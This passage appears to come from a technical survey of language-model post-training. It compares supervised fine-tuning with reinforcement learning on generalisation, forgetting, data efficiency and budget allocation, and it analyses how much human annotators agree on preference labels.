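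More SFT made the model worse in every row, while RLVR made it better. In the card game with new values, the gains from RLVR were small, and most of the gap between the two methods arose because SFT lowered the score. RLVR's gains also depended on letting the model revise its answer after the program had responded. In the text version of the card game, RLVR improved the score under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round.

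Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed SFT. When they ran it directly on the base model, every attempt failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses and the program could not extract an answer from them. Reinforcement learning also failed to repair a model that had had too much SFT. The slogan therefore compares the effects of more SFT and of reinforcement learning on a model that had already had a moderate amount of SFT.

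### The rebuttal

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The instructions never changed in the training data for either task, so a model could learn to ignore them. To test for this, they built a fake version of each task, in which the prompt announced a new rule but the program still scored answers by the old one. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on answers alone, solved 71% of card problems under the original rule, none under a new rule that counted face cards as 5, and 68% in the fake version. The model could still solve the problems, but it was applying the old rule whatever the prompt said.

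They then changed only the data. In one set, the value of the face cards varied from example to example and the prompt stated it each time. Another set included worked reasoning before each answer. For the Llama model, the percentages of card problems solved were:

| Training | Face cards worth 10 (as in the original data) | All worth 5 | Worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
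| SFT, bare answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, both | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RLVR | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varied prompts fixed the model's failure to read the rule, but they barely helped with the rule change that Chu and colleagues had used. That change also introduces numbers above 10, which the original training data never contained, so the model has to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as attend to the prompt. Worked reasoning helped much more with this change, and a Qwen model showed the same pattern, scoring 7% with varied prompts and 86% with worked reasoning. In Sokoban, varied prompts alone were enough to handle renamed moves, raising the Qwen model's score from zero to between 84% and 92%.

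The source of the worked reasoning complicates the argument for SFT. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, then kept only its solutions that reached the right answer. The SFT models therefore learned from the results of successful reinforcement learning, whereas the models in the RLVR row had only ten steps of SFT on the same reasoning before they had to find their own solutions. In Sokoban this worked badly for Llama, which reached only 43% even under the original rules.

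Whether SFT generalises poorly depends on what people mean by SFT. Both teams found that imitating bare answers under a fixed prompt does generalise poorly, but Lin and colleagues showed that the SFT loss can produce a model that follows new rules, provided that the demonstrations contain the right reasoning. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage because the model can discover that reasoning itself, whereas SFT needs a person or another model to write it. Lin and colleagues did not test whether reasoning written by people, or by a model not trained with reinforcement learning, would work as well.

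*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that handle images and text. It also looks for an explanation in the data, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples.

### Forgetting

A model that learns a new task can lose ability on old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The benchmark losses in InstructGPT were an early case, and both SFT and RLHF contributed to them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much SFT and RL make a model forget when both teach it a new task equally well.

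They trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. The SFT demonstrations came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for science. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, covering knowledge, common sense, code and instruction-following. As the new ability improved, the old ones stayed almost unchanged with RLVR but declined with SFT. The decline was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss elsewhere. SFT on the science questions produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

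Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for something that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

A developer can compute this without data from the old tasks, which is useful because nobody could list everything a language model can do.

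The clearest evidence comes from a toy experiment with a small image classifier. The network classified handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity, so "0", "2" and "8" were all correct for a picture of a 4. It had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), and the points for SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The size of the change in the network's weights was a much weaker predictor, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58. In the language models, the KL fit was looser ($R^2 = 0.71$), which the researchers attributed to noise in their estimates.

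If drift from the starting model determines forgetting, SFT should forget little when its demonstrations stay close to what the model already does. In the toy experiment, the researchers could calculate labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the network's original behaviour. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The researchers also ran SFT on outputs from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the resulting model matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. The outputs a model is trained to produce therefore matter more for forgetting than the training algorithm. Nobody knows how to calculate the ideal labels for a language model, so that result has been shown only in the toy experiment.

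### Why reinforcement learning stays close

When several answers are correct, reinforcement learning favours those the model already gives. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $\pi_0(S)$ the starting model's chance of giving one. For any policy $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log \pi_0(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the closest such policy is $\pi_0(\cdot \mid S)$, the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up.

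In the earlier example, the reference probabilities were 0.5 for response A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Suppose a program accepts both B and C as correct. The correct policy closest to the reference gives B a probability of 0.6 and C 0.4, for a KL divergence of 0.69. SFT on a demonstration of C puts all the probability on C, for a divergence of 1.61. Both policies are always correct, but the SFT policy's divergence from the reference is more than twice as large.

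Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct policy, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. The trained policy comes first in the theorem's KL divergence, whereas the starting model comes first in the best measured predictor of forgetting. This small mismatch is probably harmless, because the theorem's version predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy experiment, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

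Another explanation is that reinforcement learning uses negative examples. By Shenfeld and colleagues' account, Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, in *Reinforcement fine-tuning naturally mitigates forgetting in continual post-training*, but gave the credit to learning from wrong answers. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the science questions in four ways:

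| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | REINFORCE without negative examples: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Offline | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

The difference in forgetting came from on-policy training rather than negative examples. This is compatible with Ahmadian's finding that worse samples carry useful information, because that experiment measured how well a model learned the task, not what it forgot. However, the test covers only one task and one small model. The wrong answers for SimPO also came from another model, so the test doesn't show how offline training on the model's own mistakes would affect forgetting.

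Lambert's textbook also covers *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which compared the two kinds of training in Llama and Qwen models and likewise found less forgetting with reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty, and adds that approximately on-policy data can bring much of the benefit more efficiently.

The argument is weaker for RLHF than for RL on answers checked by a program. Such a program may accept thousands of answers as equally correct, so the policy can settle on those closest to what it already produces. A reward model gives almost every response a different score, so training keeps pushing the policy towards higher scores, and the KL penalty has to limit how far it moves. InstructGPT's benchmark losses also fit the KL account poorly, because they occurred despite on-policy training and a much stronger KL penalty didn't reverse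 them. This may be partly because the penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model, in which some forgetting had already occurred.

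## How much data each method needs

"Sample efficiency" has four meanings in work on post-training. It can refer to the number of labels people supply, the price of those labels, the number of responses the model generates, or the computation used in training. A method can be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage needed no new human labels, but the model had to generate many responses. DPO doesn't require the model to generate responses during training, but in Swamy's experiments it performed worse than online DPO with the same human comparisons.

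The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, separates computation from information with an identity:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

Reinforcement learning on long reasoning uses many FLOPs (arithmetic operations) per reward and gets little information from each reward. The model may write tens of thousands of tokens to get one reward, and a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the reward carries only 0.08 bit on average.

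### What one label can tell a model

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it also carries at most one bit, and less if people make mistakes. Suppose two annotators agree 73% of the time, which is close to the rate among InstructGPT's contractors. Suppose also that each pair has one true answer and that the annotators err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability $p$,

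$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73, \qquad p \approx 0.84$$

The information in one label is what remains of the full bit after subtracting the uncertainty that these errors leave:

$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.36 \text{ bit}$$

Under these assumptions, three labels on three different pairs carry 1.09 bits, while three labels on the same pair carry 0.71 bits because they partly repeat one another.

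A demonstration can carry far more information than a comparison because it picks out one answer from an enormous number of possible ones. If the SFT loss on a 200-token answer averages one bit per token, the answer carries 200 bits, as much as about 550 of these comparisons at a third of a bit each. The bit count overstates the demonstration's value, since most of those bits specify the exact wording, which a developer may not care about, while all the information in a comparison is about which response is better.

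*LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies similar arithmetic to RLVR. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, made 5.3 million attempts and so received at most 5.3 million bits. About 26,500 demonstrations of the kind just described contain that much information, a small number by current standards. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Beren (2026) recalls accepting this reasoning at first, then finding it hard to explain why reinforcement learning kept succeeding. The number of bits evidently doesn't predict how much a model will improve.

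Some direct evidence suggests that a model can learn more from a few demonstrations than from many comparisons. For *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations in a personal style and also judged 500 pairs of responses from Mistral 7B. Training on the four demonstrations with a method called DITTO gave better results than training on the 500 comparisons with DPO. Even when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, the researchers needed more than 500 comparisons to match DITTO. The test covered one person's taste, and each win rate was based on only 20 outputs. DITTO also isn't plain SFT, because it treats each demonstration as better than the model's own attempts and so turns a few demonstrations into many comparisons. Still, the result makes sense, because people can only choose between responses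 that the model already writes, while a demonstration can show it something it would never have written.

Research on robots suggests collecting demonstrations before comparisons. In the 2022 thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, demonstrations give a robot a coarse idea of what a person wants, and comparisons then refine particular aspects. The thesis proves that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. The proof assumes a particular model of human behaviour and a robot that chooses its questions based on what it has already learned. DPO normally uses a fixed set of comparisons, which doesn't meet the second condition.

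### Dividing a fixed number of examples

A developer who can collect only a certain number of examples has to decide how many should be demonstrations and how many comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this choice in *Balancing the Budget*, using more than 1,000 training runs with totals of 100 to 20,000 examples. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school mathematics problems. For each total, they used all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the examples for SFT and the rest for DPO. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

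With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more, the best mixes had more comparisons than demonstrations, often three to one. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with 75% used for SFT.

The larger set in that last result had 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, against 1,250 and 3,750 in the smaller one. The extra 13,750 demonstrations produced no measurable improvement, even when followed by 1,250 more comparisons. Either the first thousand or so demonstrations provided most of the benefit SFT could give before DPO, or long SFT left the model less able to learn from comparisons. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show that comparisons are always the better data to collect, since on mathematics even the best mix was only modestly better than SFT alone.

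This low threshold resembles LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations, but it marks the point where comparisons become worth buying. More demonstrations can still help beyond that point.

### The cold-start problem

Leaving out SFT worked badly. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on base models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. With enough data, the 8-billion-parameter model improved at summarizing and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem.

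In one example, the task is to find the price of a pair of boots that cost five dollars more than two pairs of heels together. The base model gave the answer as $200 without showing any working. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, it wrote a numbered list but repeated the same meaningless sum from the fourth line on. When 1,000 of the 10,000 examples were demonstrations instead of comparisons, the model set out the steps and reached the right answer, $104. With only the 1,000 demonstrations and no DPO, it set out the steps properly but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them.

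The researchers also checked 50 answers by hand. DPO alone had encouraged some step-by-step reasoning, but the model didn't follow the required format. Its answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data. Spending under 10% of the budget on SFT first could fix the format and raise performance on mathematics tests by 15% to 20%. Adding demonstrations improved instruction-following more gradually.

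They attribute the failure to DPO keeping the model close to its reference model, which in this case is a base model that rarely solves problems step by step. After a little SFT, the reference already writes in the right form, so the preference comparisons can improve accuracy. Raghavendra writes elsewhere that SFT takes care of the style, which saves a weak signal for the reasoning. Loosening the constraint with a smaller $\beta$ improved DPO's mathematics results on the base model, which supports this explanation. The improvement was slight, though, so the constraint is probably not the whole cause.

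How the team made its mathematics pairs suggests another cause. A Llama model already trained with SFT on 1,000 worked solutions wrote both responses in each pair, and GPT-4o scored them. Most pairs therefore probably contain two answers in the same format. If both begin with "Step 1", DPO raises the probability of that opening because of the preferred answer and lowers it by exactly as much because of the rejected one. A model can learn from these comparisons which of two step-by-step solutions is better, but almost nothing about how to write one. The budget also leaves out the 1,000 solutions used to train the Llama model, so it understates what was needed to produce the comparisons.

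Reinforcement learning that samples from the model doesn't have this weakness. If a base model sometimes writes out its steps and gets a higher reward when it does, training will reinforce the habit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from such a model. These methods have a cold-start problem when the model almost never produces anything that gets a better reward, as in Chu's attempt with a base model.

### What the labels cost

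These results count examples, which would be the same as counting money only if a demonstration and a comparison had the same price. Raghavendra and colleagues give the following figures for one example of each:

| Who supplies it | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, at February 2025 prices | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |
| People | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 |

The GPT-4o prices come from the team's own mathematics data and give a ratio of about two to one. The prices for people come from two separate projects. The team puts that ratio between one and two, but its figures give 0.75 to 1.5, so a demonstration might be cheaper. The estimate for demonstrations comes from Dynabench, where crowd workers wrote short test items for language models, and a specialist's long worked answer would cost far more.

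The team recalculated its results for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. After some initial SFT, buying comparisons was usually better than buying more demonstrations. SFT remained better when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

Raghavendra and colleagues and a later team both treat the cost of computation as negligible. That is right when people write the data, but doubtful when models do. Raghavendra and colleagues put the computing cost at $0.00001 per example, but their reported rental price of $1.75 an hour and speed of 10,000 examples an hour imply about $0.0002. The later team estimates $0.0003 for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, which is more than a quarter of the price of a GPT-4o comparison.

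### How much the split matters

That later team, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, asked how far a developer can stray from the best split without losing much. Let $P(r)$ be a model's score when a share $r$ of the examples goes to SFT. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal region is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, \max_{r'} P(r') \,\}$$

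They used the same four tasks and five splits, and mostly the same data, with budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples in the main analysis. At a tolerance of 10%, the region covered 55% to 75% of the possible splits on most tasks for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Splits that worked on small models usually worked on larger ones in the same family. This suggests a procedure that takes little compute, which is to try the five splits on the smallest model, keep those within 5% or 10% of its best score, and use the midpoint of that range for the large model. The midpoint fell within the large model's own range in 94.3% of cases at a tolerance of 5%, and in 97.1% at 10%. Dividing the examples equally was less reliable, since even a wide range of good splits can lie well to one side. For Llama models trained to be helpful, an equal split came within 5% of the best score only 20% of the time, compared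 with 95% for the procedure.

The region generally widened as models grew, but part of this follows from the definition. The tolerance is a percentage of the model's best score, so it is larger in points for a better model. With a 10% tolerance, a small model that solves at most 20% of the problems can lose two percentage points, while a large model that solves 80% can lose eight. A split that lowers both scores by five points therefore counts as near-optimal only for the large model. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving every model in a family the same margin in points. The widening largely remained for Qwen but weakened for Llama, and on mathematics it reversed, with only one acceptable split left for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

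A region can also be wide because training improved the model only a little. Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 for helpfulness before any of this training and about 2.3 after it. A 10% tolerance puts the threshold at about 2.07, so the model would nearly qualify without this training. The tolerance is similarly generous on mathematics, where a good mix was only modestly better than SFT alone.

Developers limited by computation also have little freedom in how they split their budget between SFT and DPO. DPO takes two to three times as much GPU time per example as SFT. When Wang and colleagues fixed the GPU time for mathematics and varied the number of examples, only one split came within 10% of the best result for the smallest Llama model. For the largest, such splits covered a quarter of the range.

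Neither study provides much evidence about RLHF with a reward model trained on human feedback. Raghavendra's team used DPO and a related offline method on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Wang's team mainly used DPO, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It also checked the pattern on Llama models using GRPO, with reward models or automatic scores. Both teams used LoRA, which trains adapters instead of the full model. Thinking Machines found that LoRA can match full training for SFT on datasets of this size and for reinforcement learning, but does clearly worse when applied only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Wang's team applied it only to those layers, so its models may have learned less from each example than they could have.

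### More data and larger reward models in RLHF

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, come closer to RLHF as developers practise it. Their reward models learned from human preferences for general chat and from correctness labels for mathematics and code, so the results mix two kinds of feedback. They started from an SFT version of GLM4-9B, which averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, and trained it with PPO. The averages afterwards were:

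| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Using a larger reward model helped more than using four times as many responses per prompt, and with the larger model the extra responses added almost nothing. But on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model gave better results, and using 16 responses per prompt gave worse results than using fewer. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model fitted the noise in people's preferences. If so, larger reward models help mainly when the preference labels are reliable.

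Training the policy on more prompts helped only slightly. Over a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but scores on tasks such as mathematics and programming improved little after the early stage. Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. A fixed reward model may be less useful for training a stronger policy, or the stronger policy may have had less room to improve.

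Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that more prompts could do harm. In their test of a way to select prompts before PPO, overall performance fell when they raised the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50%. They conclude that good training prompts are scarce.

Adding data for the reward model was more effective. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, then used them to choose the best of several answers. For the same total number of solutions, covering more questions worked better than collecting more solutions to each, and the gain was nearly linear in the number of questions. The labels recorded whether solutions were correct, so the experiment doesn't show that adding human preference data would help as much.

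### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A reward model learns much more from some comparisons than from others. In the example with annotators who are right 84% of the time, a label carries 0.36 bit if the reward model gives each response an equal chance of being better. If the model already gives one response a 95% chance, and that probability is well calibrated, the label adds only about 0.07 bit. A developer who could find the pairs the model is uncertain about might need far fewer labels.

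Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tried this at Google DeepMind. Their reward model gave each response a range of plausible scores instead of a single one. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and an algorithm chose two to compare. The best algorithm, double Thompson sampling, draws two plausible sets of scores and picks the top response from each, so both responses have some chance of being the best of the 100. It needed far fewer comparisons than picking pairs at random. It also beat choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome, which can waste labels on responses already known to be poor. The researchers didn't train the policy, and used the reward model only to select among 100 responses.

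In a follow-up that did train the policy, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four versions of RLHF on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model:

- **Offline:** the SFT model writes all the pairs, and the reward model and then the policy train once.
- **Periodic:** the latest policy writes a new set of pairs every 400 batches, and both models train again from the start on all the data.
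- **Online:** both models update after every batch of 64 comparisons.
- **Information-directed:** as online, but the algorithm also chooses the most informative pair from 16 responses.

To find that pair, the last version runs 100 small networks on top of the reward model and picks the two responses for which the networks' predicted outcomes differ most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

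The information-directed version matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues report large gains both from updating online and from choosing which pairs to compare. Online training without a reward model did better than offline RLHF but much worse than online training with a reward model. This is consistent with Swamy's experiments, in which reward models also had an advantage.

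Online training also tended to collapse after a while. The team prevented this by adding a small constant to the weight on every response. If one response has a 70% chance of beating another, the usual weights are +0.2 and −0.2. With a constant of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so training reinforces good responses more strongly than it discourages bad ones.

The tenfold saving was measured with simulated labels, not human ones. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human choices, supplied the labels and also judged the final models. Its choices were sampled at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, which the trained reward models also assume. Real annotators may depart from that assumption in ways that reduce the method's advantage.

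The paper's better-known figure, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation in which a million comparisons would match a billion under offline RLHF. That billion is 5,000 times as many comparisons as the experiments used. The curve fitted to the win rate after $n$ comparisons, $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$, also assumes that every version's win rate would approach 100% as comparisons increase. The team reports that earlier work on active choice found savings of two to five times.

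*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also makes a theoretical case for the approach. It argues that offline RLHF wastes costly feedback because its questions are fixed in advance, and it proposes online methods with provable guarantees.

Lee and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that choosing pairs actively gave no consistent improvement in win rate over choosing them at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. They used online DPO on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. They suggest that a modern model's own responses are already varied and informative enough for a random choice to work well.

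The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods select nearly opposite kinds of pairs. Asghari's algorithm picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. The method that Oh and colleagues tested picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain, but then picks the pairs with the largest gap between the two implied rewards, which are the pairs the model already ranks most confidently. By the calculation above, labels on such pairs should carry little information, but they may still make training steadier. With Gemma 2B, random selection sometimes caused general ability to collapse. Under one judge, it lowered scores on standard benchmarks by about 10 points on average, while active selection caused almost no loss.

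## Disagreement among annotators

Two people who compare the same pair of responses often choose differently. Preference training turns their choices into one ranking. This makes sense if they disagreed because one of them overlooked an error, since training should average out the mistake. But if they want different things, a single ranking will suit one of them better than the other.

### How often people agree

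In the projects that established RLHF for language models, two annotators agreed on which of two outputs was better about three quarters of the time. Random guessing would produce agreement half the time. Stiennon and colleagues gave their contractors a list of criteria in order of importance, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Ouyang and colleagues also wrote detailed instructions and used a screening test, but contractors hired without the test agreed with one another slightly more often than those who had passed it.

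Agreement was lower on responses from an early Anthropic assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest response or, in a separate exercise, the more harmful one, and largely let them decide what those words meant.

Recent agreement figures vary even more. People agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs in *TaP* (2025), which presents a way of generating preference data. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers agreed little more often than chance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistent people were with their own earlier judgments by having ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days.

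| Source | Question | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Which summary is better? | Contractors with researchers | 77% |
| | | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| | | Contractors with one another | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | How do these responses rank? | Contractors who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| | | Contractors who supplied none | 77.3% |
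| Bai and colleagues | Which response is more helpful and honest, or more harmful? | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
| *TaP* | Which model's response is better? | People with one another | Nearly 80% |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Which output do you prefer overall? | Readers with one another | 51.9% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which answer would you rather receive? | The same people, three days apart | 68.0% |

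Agreement depends on both who the annotators are and which responses they compare. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports agreement ranging from about 65%, when the least proficient contractors compared two summaries from the same RLHF policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient compared a model's summary with one written by a person. Agreement can therefore fall as models improve and their responses become harder to tell apart.

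The last row of the table is a useful baseline. If people repeat only 68% of their own choices, two people with identical tastes would also disagree about a third of the time. The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 75 comparisons. Those comparisons tested how a model used its memory of the user, which may be unusually hard to judge.

### Percentages and chance-corrected scores

Many papers report a score that corrects for chance instead of a percentage. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that guessing would produce:

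$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. With two options that people choose about equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, so Ouyang's 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of 0.45 and Bai's 63% to 0.26. The readers' 51.9% corresponds to 0.038, the same value the paper reports for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure.

When annotators also mark how much better a response is, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The penalty is 36 when two annotators choose −3 and 3 but only 4 when they choose −1 and 1, even though both pairs disagree about which response is better.

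Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed much of the disagreement before calculating their weighted kappa of 0.890, which looks far better than anything in the table. Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes the same procedure for an earlier dataset. That dataset's kappa was 0.843 after this filtering and 0.878 after ties were removed.

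Such a filter produces high agreement scores even from random labels. Suppose three annotators pick among the six options at random. Their labels fall within two points of one another for 28% of pairs, and the weighted kappa on those pairs is 0.83. The labels in HelpSteer3 aren't random, since reward models trained on them beat earlier ones by about ten points on two benchmarks. But the kappa of 0.890 covers only the pairs that passed the filter, so it doesn't show how often annotators agree overall.

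Annotators agree much less before their ratings are filtered. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings was 0.465 at first and rose to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed every annotation.

### The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy

Researchers usually test a reward model by checking how often it predicts a person's choice. If people disagree, even a perfect model will miss some of those choices. Let $s$ be the share of people who prefer the first response in a pair. The chance that two people agree, $a$, and the best accuracy any model can reach, $c$, are averages over all pairs:

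$$a = \mathbb{E}\big[s^2 + (1-s)^2\big], \qquad c = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(s, 1-s)\big]$$

An agreement rate alone doesn't determine the ceiling, but it does limit it to a range:

$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

Ouyang's agreement rate of 72.6% puts the ceiling on prediction accuracy between 72.6% and 83.6%. The ceiling is 83.6% if people split about 84 to 16 on every pair, which was the assumption behind the earlier estimate of the information in a label. It is 72.6% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest. Ouyang's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, which is between 0.2 and about 11 points below the ceiling, depending on how the disagreement was distributed.

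For summaries, Stiennon's data suggest a ceiling near the top of the range. Taking the majority choice of three contractors raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would rise to about 78% if people favored one summary by the same margin in every pair, and wouldn't rise at all if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Most disputed pairs therefore had a majority view, though the people in the minority weren't necessarily mistaken.

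A reward model can also be more reliable than the individual annotators it learned from, because it averages over the judgments of many people. The largest reward model in Bai et al. agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

Researchers need many labels for each item to locate a ceiling precisely. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the ceiling for emotion labels and attributes at least a third of the error on one standard dataset to disagreement that no model could remove. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides suitable data for preferences, collected by having 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. For some pairs, their judgments were spread almost evenly across all the options. Reward models' scores matched average human ratings less well when people disagreed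 or when the responses had similar ratings. Part of that drop is expected, because correlations shrink when the items being ranked are nearly equal.

### Mistakes, tastes, values and readings

Some disagreement comes from error. Bai's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking. Stiennon's researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons when they worked alone and on about 95% after discussing them. Some may have deferred to others during discussion, but such a large rise suggests that they had disagreed because they overlooked something or applied the criteria differently, rather than because they had fixed tastes.

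Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of mostly real requests to chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different responses, unless all of the preferences were slight. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded what seemed to divide the annotators, allowing several causes per pair.

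| What divided people | Kind of difference | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Taste | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | Taste | 20% | 32% |
| Style of creative writing | Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Taste or background | 10% | 10% |
| An unclear prompt | Reading | 20% | 22% |
| Two ways of refusing | Values | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Values | 16% | 0% |
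| Errors in a response | Mistake, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

For example, one answer to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift was 356 words long, and another was 53. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database and the other displayed a command prompt. Each response fits a reasonable reading of the request.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most disagreement and that annotator error explains little. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses rather than asking the annotators. Responses usually differ in length, so a careless choice between them would look like a difference in preference. Having the same people judge the same pairs twice would help separate preference from error, because only choices based on preference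 should persist.

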